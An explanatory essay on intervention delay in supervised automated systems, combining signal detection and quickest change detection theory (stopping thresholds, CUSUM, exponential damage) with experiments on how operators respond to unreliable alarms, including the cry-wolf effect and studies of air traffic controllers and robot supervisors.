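# Why people intervene late in automated systems, and what the delay costs

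## When waiting for certainty makes sense and when it does not

Many automated systems, including power grids, pipelines, trains, hospital monitors and AI software agents, are supervised by an operator who can stop or correct them. The operator has little to do most of the time and steps in when something goes wrong. Operators often step in late, and in many cases they had already seen a warning and were waiting to be surer of it while the system kept running. Waiting is not necessarily a mistake, since most warnings turn out to be harmless and a needless stop wastes money or time, or even reduces safety. Whether waiting is a mistake depends on how likely the fault is, what would be lost by stopping, how fast further evidence arrives and how fast the damage grows.

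In an invented example, a technician supervises a plant that doses chlorine into a town's drinking water. At 02:00 a valve sticks open and the dose begins to rise. At 02:04 an analyser in the outlet pipe measures chlorine above the limit and an alarm sounds. The technician notices it at 02:06. The same analyser has given two wrong readings that week, so she waits ten minutes for the next sample. At 02:16 the new reading is higher still, and she believes it. She needs a duty manager's approval to shut the plant down, and the manager answers the phone at 02:21. She presses the stop button at 02:22, and the outlet valve finishes closing at 02:27.

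An alarm (or alert) is a machine's signal that something may need a person's attention. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, like the two wrong readings earlier in the week. A miss is a fault that triggers no alarm. A silent failure is a fault that continues with no signal reaching a person, either because no alarm sounded and nothing else revealed the fault, or because a correct alarm was lost on its way to the control room. The base rate is how often the fault occurs, whether or not an alarm sounds.

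### The steps of intervention delay

Intervention delay is the time from the first usable signal to the moment a person's action takes effect. For the technician, it is 23 minutes, from 02:04 to 02:27. Harm also occurs in the four minutes before the alarm, but that time counts as sensor delay because nobody in the control room could have acted yet.

| Step | What ends it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
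| Signal | The alarm sounds at 02:04 | (the clock starts) |
| Notice | The technician sees it | 2 minutes |
| Belief | She accepts that the fault is real | 10 minutes |
| Authority to act | The manager approves a shutdown | 5 minutes |
| Action | She presses the stop button | 1 minute |
| Effect | The valve finishes closing | 5 minutes |

Each step has its own remedy. A louder alarm does not shorten the ten-minute belief step, nor does a better analyser shorten the five-minute phone call. The steps can also overlap. If the technician had phoned the manager at 02:06, while the second sample was running, she would have had permission by 02:11 and the valve would have closed at 02:22, with no loss of certainty. However, the operator chooses to wait only in the belief step, so the question of when waiting is reasonable arises there.

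### Why most alarms can be false

In signal detection theory, the standard description of how detectors go wrong, an alarm sounds when a measurement passes a limit. Healthy and faulty systems produce overlapping ranges of readings, so no limit separates them perfectly. An alarm is a hit if there is a fault and a false alarm if there is not; silence is a miss if there is a fault and a correct rejection if there is not. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better sensor, one whose readings for healthy and faulty systems overlap less.

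The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate of faults as much as on the detector. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 hour of every 1,000, and that the alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and 1% of the hours without one. Of 100,000 hours, 100 contain a fault, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 healthy hours. Of these 1,098 alarms, 99, or about 9%, are true. Even with a detector that most buyers would call excellent, an operator who assumes that any given alarm is false will be right about ten times out of eleven.

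Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this point about cars. Designers had built sensitive warning systems with low false-alarm rates, but the probability of a collision given an alarm could still be quite low because collisions are so rare. Silence, by contrast, is very informative. In the example above, a fault is present in only one of the 98,902 hours when the detector is silent.

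Raising the detector's limit makes false alarms rarer but also makes it miss more faults. If readings in the healthy and faulty states follow bell curves of equal width, the curves for a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate are about 4.65 standard deviations apart. Raising the limit until false alarms are ten times rarer lowers the hit rate to about 94%. Over the 100,000 hours, the detector then gives about 100 false alarms and 94 true ones, so nearly half of its alarms are true, but it misses six faults instead of one. The timing of alerts in moving vehicles involves a similar trade-off. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes how an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary, and how frequent unnecessary alerts reduce the driver's trust in the system.

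### The probability at which stopping pays

That an alarm is probably false does not settle what to do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss that a stop avoids if the fault is real. An operator who stops risks paying *C* for nothing, with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she carries on, she risks the loss *L* with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Stopping is cheaper when

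*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The alarm in the example is true 9% of the time, so the operator should stop, even though ten of every eleven stops will be needless. Over the 1,098 alarms, stopping every time loses 999 units, while ignoring every alarm loses 99 × 20 = 1,980. Ignoring the alarms becomes the better choice once *L* falls below about ten times *C*.

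Under the same rule, an operator should sometimes wait for near-certainty. If stopping is the dangerous act, as when the machine is keeping a patient alive, *C* may be 20 and *L* only 1, and the threshold rises to 95%. The operator may also have options between a full stop and none. The technician might divert the water into a holding tank for a few minutes. If that loses 0.2 units but avoids 15 of the 20 units of loss, it is worth doing at any probability above 1.3%. A partial stop that does little harm is often the best response to doubt, because the operator can justify it with less certainty.

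*L* includes only the loss that stopping can still prevent, so damage already done gives no reason to stop, however large it is. The 9% is an average over strong and weak alarms. On the bell-curve assumption, a reading that has only just crossed the original limit is equally likely with or without a fault, so the probability of a fault stays at the base rate of 0.1%. A reading one standard deviation higher raises it to about 9.5%. An operator who can see the reading can therefore carry on after a weak alarm and stop after a strong one, while an operator who hears only a tone has to treat all alarms alike.

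### What one more look is worth

The threshold above assumes that the operator must either stop now or not stop at all, but usually she can check again first. Suppose that a second check is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's. Applied to the 1,098 alarms, it confirms 89 of the 99 real faults and about 100 of the 999 false alarms. After a confirmation, the probability of a fault is 47%, well above the threshold. After an all-clear, it is 1.1%, and the operator can carry on.

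Stopping at every alarm costs 999 units. Checking first costs about 298 units, with about 100 from needless stops and 198 from the ten real faults that the check wrongly clears. Checking therefore saves 701 units, before counting the extra damage that the 89 confirmed faults do while the operator checks. That damage cancels the saving when it reaches 7.9 units per fault. If the damage runs at one unit a minute, a five-minute check is worth making, but if the check takes ten minutes, the operator would do better to stop the plant first and check afterwards.

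A second check is worth much less than the first. After one confirmation has raised the probability to 47%, a contrary result from a check of the same quality brings it back to 9%, which still calls for a stop, so that check alone cannot change what the operator should do. It would take two all-clears in a row, and under these assumptions seeking them is worthwhile only if each check adds less than about 0.7 units of damage, compared with 7.9 for the first check. Yet an operator who wants to be 95% sure before acting needs three confirmations in a row, since two bring her only to 89%. Waiting for certainty is a mistake here because she keeps gathering evidence and growing more confident long after any likely result could change her decision.

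The calculation depends on the second check being independent. A repeat reading from the same analyser may be affected by the same defect as the first, in which case it is weaker evidence than its nominal accuracy suggests. A sample taken by hand or a reading from a different instrument is usually better evidence.

Mathematicians have solved the general version of this problem, in which the operator can look again as often as she likes. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the solution that Albert Shiryaev found in the 1960s, which compares the expected loss from a false stop with the expected loss from continuing at each moment. The expected loss from continuing is the loss from another unit of delay, weighted by the probability that the fault is already present, plus the expected loss from acting as well as possible from the next moment on. If a fault is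 equally likely to begin in any period, the best rule is to update the probability of a fault after every reading and stop when it passes a fixed level. That level is higher than it would be if the operator could not look again, because the chance to look again makes continuing less risky, but it does not rise as she becomes more reluctant. *A Quickest Detection Problem with an Observation Cost* (Dalang and Shiryaev, 2015) studies a version in which observing also adds to the loss. For a person at a console, that added loss is part of the interruption cost, which can now be measured for some kinds of work.

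### Detecting a change as fast as possible

Shiryaev's rule requires a base rate, which may be unknown for rare faults. Older methods from industrial quality control don't need one. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed plotting measurements on a chart and raising an alarm when one fell outside set limits. His method uses only the latest measurement, so it is slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, so that many weak signs could add up to a strong one.

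For each reading, the procedure divides the probability of that reading if the system were faulty by its probability if the system were healthy, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. The result is positive when the reading is evidence of a fault and negative when it is evidence against one. The procedure adds each result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit.

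Suppose that healthy readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fault shifts their average to 1. Each reading then adds its value minus 0.5 to the total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Two healthy readings of 0.1 and −0.6 therefore leave the total at zero. Four readings after a fault, at 1.3, 0.9, 1.8 and 0.7, take it to 0.8, 1.2, 2.5 and 2.7, though none of the four readings would look remarkable alone. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, the total drifts downwards before the change and climbs after it, and the rule detects this change of direction. Without the reset, a long healthy period could push the total far below zero, and later evidence of a fault would first have to bring it back up.

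The speed of the climb matters most here. It is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written *I* below, and is the average log-ratio per minute once the fault is present. It measures how much information a minute of readings carries about the fault. A typical minute multiplies the odds of a fault by about 1.65 if *I* is 0.5 and by about 1.05 if *I* is 0.05. In the example just given, with one reading a minute, *I* is 0.5. A fault that shifted the average by only a third of a standard deviation would give about 0.05.

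In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden gave the first theory of how well any such rule can perform when nothing is known about when the fault begins. He measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs in a healthy system, here called *G*. He measured delay in the worst case, assuming the least favourable moment for the fault to begin and the least favourable readings before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a paper on his contributions, recounts that he then showed that Page's rule approaches the best possible performance as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides later proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

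For rare false alarms the mean delay is about

ln(*G*) / *I*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reason is simple enough to state in words. To keep false alarms as rare as one per *G* minutes, the limit on the running total has to be about ln(*G*). Each minute after the fault adds *I* to the total on average, so the total needs ln(*G*) divided by *I* minutes to get there. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) puts the argument in these terms and applies it to language models, with the aim of catching the word at which a model's output starts to be false. The signal there is strong, an estimated 3.5 units of information per token (a word or part of a word), and the floor on delay works out at between one and two tokens.

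Weak signals, by contrast, take time to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series of readings whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation halfway through. The change is not visible in the plot, and Shiryaev's rule needs about 500 readings after the change to detect it. An operator cannot do much to speed this up, because the information is not yet in the data.

Mean delay grows with the logarithm of *G*, so making false alarms much rarer adds proportionally little delay. With *I* at 0.5, a detector that gives one false alarm per 1,000 minutes has a mean delay of about 14 minutes, and one that gives a false alarm per 10,000 minutes, or roughly one a week, has a mean delay of about 18. With *I* at 0.05, the delays are 138 and 184 minutes. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and found that the delay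 of Page's rule grew linearly with the logarithm of *G*, at the slope the formula predicts.

The 1992 paper *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* offers a practical way to combine the running total with one more look. The operator samples the process at a constant rate until the CUSUM alarm sounds, then gathers data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or the process stops. Faster sampling saves time by raising *I*. If the technician can draw a sample every minute after an alarm, instead of the usual every ten minutes, she reaches the same certainty in a tenth of the time.

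### Damage that grows while the operator waits

Many kinds of damage do not fit the assumption used so far, that a minute of delay does the same harm whenever it occurs. Halme and Koivunen name health care, power grids and communication networks as settings in which a fault may set off a cascade, so that the effects of delay multiply. The logarithm is much less reassuring in these settings.

The following calculation is not a published result. It combines the delay formula with an assumed rate of growth. Suppose that damage grows at a rate *r* per minute, so that after *t* minutes it is e^(*rt*) times what it was at the start. Making false alarms *k* times rarer lengthens the mean delay by ln(*k*)/*I* minutes, and in those extra minutes the damage grows by a factor of

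e^(*r* × ln(*k*) / *I*) = *k*^(*r*/*I*).

Suppose damage doubles every 10 minutes, so *r* is about 0.069, and an alarm is adjusted to make false alarms ten times rarer. With a strong signal (*I* = 0.5), the adjustment adds 4.6 minutes of delay, and the damage at the mean delay rises by a factor of 1.4. With a weak signal (*I* = 0.05), it adds 46 minutes, enough for more than four and a half doublings, and the damage rises by a factor of about 24. The same adjustment is worthwhile in the first plant and disastrous in the second because *r*/*I*, the ratio of how fast damage grows to how fast evidence accumulates, is ten times higher in the second.

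The calculation has limits. The delay formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a refined estimate of this kind, for Shiryaev's rule, with simulations. When about one alarm in eight was false, the estimated delay was 10.3 readings and the simulated delay was 6.9. When only a few alarms in a million were false, the estimated delay was 30.2 readings and the simulated delay was 27.6. Damage also cannot keep doubling for ever, because there is only so much of a plant, network or town to damage.

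A more serious limit is that expected damage exceeds the damage at the mean delay. Delays vary from one fault to the next, and with exponential growth a single long delay adds more damage than several short ones save. For bell-curve readings, this raises the factor of 1.4 in the strong-signal case to about 1.5. In the weak-signal case, expected damage is infinite unless some ceiling stops the growth, because damage that grows faster than about a quarter of *I* per minute rises faster than the probability of a very long delay falls. Poor (1998) similarly concluded in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* that Page's rule can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with the best rule when the penalty for delay grows exponentially.

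The better rule that Poor derived is a small change to Page's. As Halme and Koivunen describe it, the rule adds a fixed amount to the running total at every step, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of delay grows per step. In the terms used here, that amount is *r* per minute. Elapsed time therefore counts towards the alarm, which comes sooner. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that exponential cost calls for an earlier alarm than steady cost in a continuous-time version of the problem. In the weak-signal example, healthy readings lower the total by 0.05 a minute on average and the added amount raises it by 0.069, so the total climbs towards a stop even when nothing is wrong. When damage outpaces evidence to this degree, the operator needs a rule closer to a timer than to a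 detector, which sets in advance when the system must stop if doubt remains.

Delay matters least when damage builds up at a steady rate, as with a leak at constant pressure. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) shows that exponential damage approaches this steady case as its growth rate shrinks towards zero. Some losses level off, as when an intruder has already copied everything of value, so most of the harm comes from the early minutes of delay. Sudden damage happens all at once, as when a train reaches an occupied stretch of track, and delay does no harm before that moment. The table shows what happens to each of the three main kinds of damage when false alarms fall from one per 1,000 minutes to one per 10,000.

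| Damage after the fault | Strong signal (mean delay rises from 14 to 18 minutes) | Weak signal (mean delay rises from 138 to 184 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, one unit a minute | Rises by a third, or 4.6 units | Rises by a third, or 46 units |
| Exponential, doubling every 10 minutes | 1.4 times as much at the mean delay | About 24 times as much at the mean delay |
| Sudden, all of it at minute 30 | Avoided in most cases with either setting | Suffered in most cases with either setting |

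These delays cover only the time to detect the fault, and the human steps add to it. Noticing, getting permission, pressing the button and waiting for the valve took the technician 13 minutes in total. If the damage doubles every 10 minutes, those 13 minutes multiply it by about 2.5. The tenfold change in false alarms has a smaller effect than that when the signal is strong and a much larger one when it is weak. So when the evidence is clear, shortening the phone call helps more than adjusting the alarm.

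When damage is sudden, looking again does no harm until it is too late to prevent the damage, and that point comes earlier than it seems. If the harm will occur 30 minutes after the alarm, and permission, action and effect take 11 minutes, the operator must decide by minute 19. She can only work this out if she knows when the harm is due, and often she does not, because the fault may have begun well before the first signal. *Delay-Penalty Comparison* identifies the same difficulty mathematically, showing that when damage is not steady, the penalty for waiting another minute depends on how long ago the fault began, which the operator cannot observe. Not knowing this does no harm when damage is steady, but otherwise an operator who counts from the moment she noticed the alarm will tend to think she has more time than she does.

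## Experiments on when people respond to unreliable alarms

The stopping threshold describes what an operator should do. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people respond to unreliable alarms, usually by giving students a task to keep them busy, sounding alarms that are often wrong, and recording how many the students answer and how quickly.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

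Breznitz (1984) described an early series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf*. He began with a simple threat and moved on to situations in which people could protect themselves or had other work to do. He varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the time available for protection, and he tried to restore the credibility of the warnings by explaining why earlier ones had been false. Researchers now use the term cry-wolf effect for the tendency to answer alarms slowly, or not at all, after many false ones.

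The effect does not grow evenly with the share of false alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured response times at different positive predictive values, meaning the share of warnings that were true. Most responses were quick when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but people became clearly slower when only 25% were. A slow response is less serious than no response, but it means the operator starts checking later and so intervenes later.

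In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding hand-eye coordination task while cockpit alarms sounded, 25, 50 or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true, for example, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none. In Bliss (1993), *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

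Matching wastes information that the operator has, although it feels like a fair compromise. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alarms are true and that nothing distinguishes them from the rest. An operator who matches answers 20 alarms, in effect at random, and on average 4 of those are true and 16 are false. She therefore makes 32 errors (16 needless responses and 16 missed faults), while ignoring every alarm would produce only 20. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless response, matching causes 16 + (16 × 20) = 336 units of harm, compared with 400 for ignoring every alarm and 80 for answering every alarm.

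Matching is a mixture of answering every alarm and answering none, so its expected loss always lies between the expected losses of those two policies. The operator does at least as well by answering every alarm if 20% is above her stopping threshold and none if it is below. Answering only a fifth of them makes sense if she has evidence besides the alarm itself that lets her pick out the fifth most likely to be true.

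### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished two ways operators depend on an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not acting or checking while the system is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe his argument that the two are largely independent, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. On this view, a technician whose chlorine analyser has given several false alarms will hesitate at the next one, but will have no reason to take extra samples by hand while the analyser is silent. If it had instead missed a real overdose, she would take the extra samples and still respond promptly to an alarm.

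Other experiments have cast doubt on such a clear separation between compliance and reliance. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both. If false alarms make a control room operator distrust the whole system, she also spends time checking it while it is silent, and a detector tuned to avoid misses loses part of its advantage.

Ignoring alarms can also help operators by leaving them more attention for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to perform a tracking task, similar to flying, while an alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and their tracking improved. Some apparent carelessness may therefore be a decision to put attention where it is most useful.

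### Responding when no check is possible

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic while inspecting containers of the finished product, which arrived at a rate of about six a minute. A control system showed a red light for containers it classified as bad and a green light for the rest, and participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. The light was red for 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers to create five groups in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the red lights were correct.

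Before the test, everyone practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer marking each mistake, and then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong. Not knowing how reliable the system was therefore cannot explain much of what they did. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether it was a needless rework or a missed fault. Because the penalties were equal, the stopping threshold is 50%.

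In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether a light was a true alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, the group with 10% true alarms answered about 16% of its alarms, and the groups with 70% and 90% answered almost all of theirs. Nearly two-thirds of the participants either answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms, so most individuals were not probability matching, although the averages for the less reliable alarms look like it. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 people ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. Those who answered some usually answered more than matching would predict. In the group where 50% of the alarms were true, for example, they answered 66%.

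This is a much higher share of all-or-none responders than Bliss and his co-authors had found. One possible reason is whether people could check the alarms. In Bliss's later review of his own studies, as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, all-or-none responding ranged from 0 to 12% where people could check and reached 52% where they could not. The penalties in the plant simulation also made all-or-none responding the most profitable policy.

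Under those penalties, people whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time were right to ignore them, because they made fewer errors that way. The groups with less reliable alarms also completed more orders. The same habit would be disastrous in a plant where a missed fault cost 20 times as much as a needless stop. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators be required to respond to every alarm when misses are far more serious than false alarms and the alarms can't be checked. Airlines already require this of pilots for the cockpit system that warns of an imminent collision with another aircraft. Under such a rule, operators no longer decide whether to believe each alarm or guess which ones to answer.

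### What checking gains and what it costs

The second experiment let 80 new participants check whether a light was correct. They could open a menu, select the container and look at an image of its heat distribution, which was always accurate. This took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

Participants checked most of the alarms in every group except the one with 90% true alarms. The researchers had expected people to check most often when half the alarms were true, since an alarm that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong leaves little to find out. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group with 10% true alarms, where checks repeatedly showed that nothing was wrong, nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms.

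The table compares the share of correct decisions after an alarm with the highest share anyone could expect without checking whether alarms are true. The best strategy without checking is to ignore every alarm when fewer than half are true and answer every alarm when more than half are.

| Share of alarms that were true | Best expected result without checking | Result with checks available |
|---|---|---|
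| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

People with unreliable alarms made better decisions than people with reliable ones because they checked more. The group with 90% true alarms was wrong 13% of the time. Answering every alarm would have been wrong only 10% of the time, so the group must have left some true alarms unanswered.

Checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they averaged 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. The payment rules allow an estimate of whether checking was worthwhile. Each order earned 1.5 points, so completing 14 fewer meant losing about 21 points. The group with 30% true alarms saw about 47 red lights per block and gained about 47 points by raising its share of correct decisions from 70 to 95%. The group with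 10% true alarms saw about 42 red lights and gained only about 13 points by going from 90 to 98%. Checking was therefore worthwhile for the 30% group but probably not for the 10% group. The estimate is rough because it compares different people and uses an average loss of orders.

Participants also treated two equal risks differently. When 90% of alarms were true, they mostly responded immediately, accepting a one-in-ten chance of a needless rework. But they would not accept a one-in-ten chance of missing a bad container when only 10% of alarms were true, although the penalty was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem worse than the points implied, or that people find an error more tolerable when they have followed the machine's advice. In most real plants a miss is the more serious error, so being more cautious about misses would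 usually be safe.

In the third experiment, 60 participants had to inspect two measurements instead of one, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less than before, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment used the eight-second check and gave another 60 participants a third task, opening and closing valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. This changed behaviour much more. When 70% of the alarms were true, people now answered most of them without checking. When 10% were true, people ignored the majority, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response when 30 or 50% of the alarms were true.

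The cry-wolf effect depended on workload as well as on the alarms. Nearly doubling the time a check took had little effect, but adding a third task brought back much of the behaviour seen when operators could not check the alarms. An operator who seems to distrust an alarm may have too much else to do, and a more accurate detector would only partly solve that problem.

The same experiments are relevant to Meyer's distinction. In the first one, everyone in the three groups where at least 86% of green lights were correct relied on them, even though 50 to 90% of red lights were false, depending on the group. When participants could check the lights, small differences in the accuracy of green lights mattered more. They checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Under the heavier workload, that 40% fell to about 9%. Manzey and colleagues found no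 sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but their design could have hidden the kind of damage that Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported. They varied reliability through the base rate, so the groups with the highest share of false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights.

A meta-analysis in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) supports the main findings. People more often complied with alarms without checking when the alarms were more reliable, and more often relied on silence without checking when silence was more reliable. They checked more when either was less reliable. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people watched for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, which again favours Meyer. Their behaviour also moved towards a strategy that Schuler had calculated to be optimal when checks are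 available, though he cautions that the strategy needs more testing.

### Alarms with more than one level

Matching works badly because the operator cannot tell which alarms need a response. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, helps by showing how probable a fault is, for example with an amber light for weak evidence of a fault and a red light for strong evidence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such systems in 1988, and Manzey and colleagues report that these systems have significantly improved decisions where operators had no other information.

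A second alarm level can reduce the losses from the detector in the previous section, which gave 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose that readings up to one standard deviation above the limit light an amber lamp and higher readings light a red one. On the same bell-curve assumption, the red lamp lights for about 91 real faults and 44 healthy hours, so about two-thirds of red alarms are true. The amber lamp lights for about 8 faults and 955 healthy hours, so fewer than 1% of amber alarms are true. An operator who stops only for red loses 44 units in needless stops and about 165 from the faults behind the amber alarms. Her total loss is 209 units, compared with 999 if she stopped at every alarm, and she achieves this without checking any alarms.

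Telling people how reliable the alarms are overall helps less, because the figure is the same for every alarm. Schuler found that people who were told this figure adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience.

### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

A field study of professional controllers, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gave a different result. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered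 true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

These results conflict less with the laboratory findings than they seem to. If 47% of the alerts were false, 53% were true, well above the level at which people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly. Controllers can also see the aircraft on the radar display, so they resemble participants in the second plant experiment more than those in the first. They may already have assessed the two aircraft when an alert sounds, in which case earlier false alerts matter less. Training and the consequences of a collision probably matter too, since students in the laboratory stood to lose only a few euros.

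However, being able to check alerts for oneself does not always prevent the cry-wolf effect. The student pilots had a traffic display and still complied less as false alerts increased. They were also busy flying, which fits the return of the cry-wolf effect in the fourth plant experiment. The field study compared facilities instead of changing the false-alert rate in one of them, so differences in traffic and procedures could have offset a modest cry-wolf effect.

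Other field figures are harder to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts in en route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports. These estimates were based partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it would be circular to use a low response rate as evidence that nuisance alerts cause controllers to stop responding. The study by Wickens and colleagues is more informative on that point because it looked separately at true alerts.

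Alarms can also be far less reliable than any in these experiments. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored all 315 would have been wrong only twice, but either error might have led to a collision.

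### Whether earlier intervention is better

Responding too late or not at all is dangerous, but needless intervention also has drawbacks. Recent experiments with robots and automated vehicles have begun to measure when people step in unnecessarily.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. They could intervene once per tunnel system, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered. The 11 novices intervened earliest, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. The 11 participants with intermediate experience and the 5 experts gave it more time to free itself. One intermediate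 participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck, because they had noticed that it sometimes recovered within that time.

The robot covered more ground after interventions by experts and intermediates, who waited longer, than after interventions by novices or when left alone. Novices' interventions gave no significant improvement over leaving it alone. Yet novices were about as confident as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while intermediates averaged only 4.2.

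Waiting does not fully explain the experts' success, because they also gave better instructions. They directed the robot away from the obstacle, while novices and intermediates often sent it on detours. There were only five experts, and the statistical test of timing treats the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which overstates how certain the differences are. The clearest evidence against early intervention comes from the third tunnel system, where the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. It met no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, so people who intervened earlier interrupted a robot that was doing well.

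Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied needless intervention by people who monitor automated vehicles remotely. Their 24 participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at once and decided when to call a driver to take one over. For each vehicle, a timer showed how long it had been stationary and a short message gave the reason. After 10 seconds, the border of the video usually turned amber to show that the vehicle had stopped but was expected to move again. Near the end of each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one vehicle during a long stop. They kept the timer on throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of the alert, not the timer.

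The researchers expected people to miss more problems without the alert. Instead, participants intervened more often without it, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. The amber border seems to have reassured people, and once they had learned to expect it, they seem to have taken its absence as a sign of trouble. The alert therefore reduced both needless and necessary interventions. However, the period without the alert always came at the end of a trial, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the difference.

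The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not see what was happening. Bogg and Birrell attribute this to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting, and to the tension that an unfinished event creates. Participants may also simply have treated a long stop as evidence of a problem, which it was, since the stops designed to call for help lasted about 51 seconds on average and the harmless ones about 19. The vehicle's messages easily outweighed the length of the stop. When the message requested help, participants called a driver 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time.

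The experiments do not show how much trouble a person will tolerate before stepping in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) proposes a simple model of people who supervise a machine while it learns a task. Each action is scored by how far it departs from the right one. The supervisor adds up the scores over a recent window, such as the last 30 steps, and takes over when the total passes a threshold α, which is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted or trusting one. A single critical error can push the total past the threshold at once, while small errors have to accumulate.

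If each step adds 0.1 to the total, for example, a supervisor with an α of 1 intervenes after about 10 steps and one with an α of 2 after about 20. If each step adds only 0.05, a 30-step window never contains much more than 1.5, so the second supervisor never intervenes, however long the drift continues. A running total without a window, such as Page's, can keep climbing. The researchers assumed this model to train machines and did not test whether people's decisions follow it. They did observe that people supervising a simulated car sometimes saw it going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover, and that some took over too late to prevent a crash.

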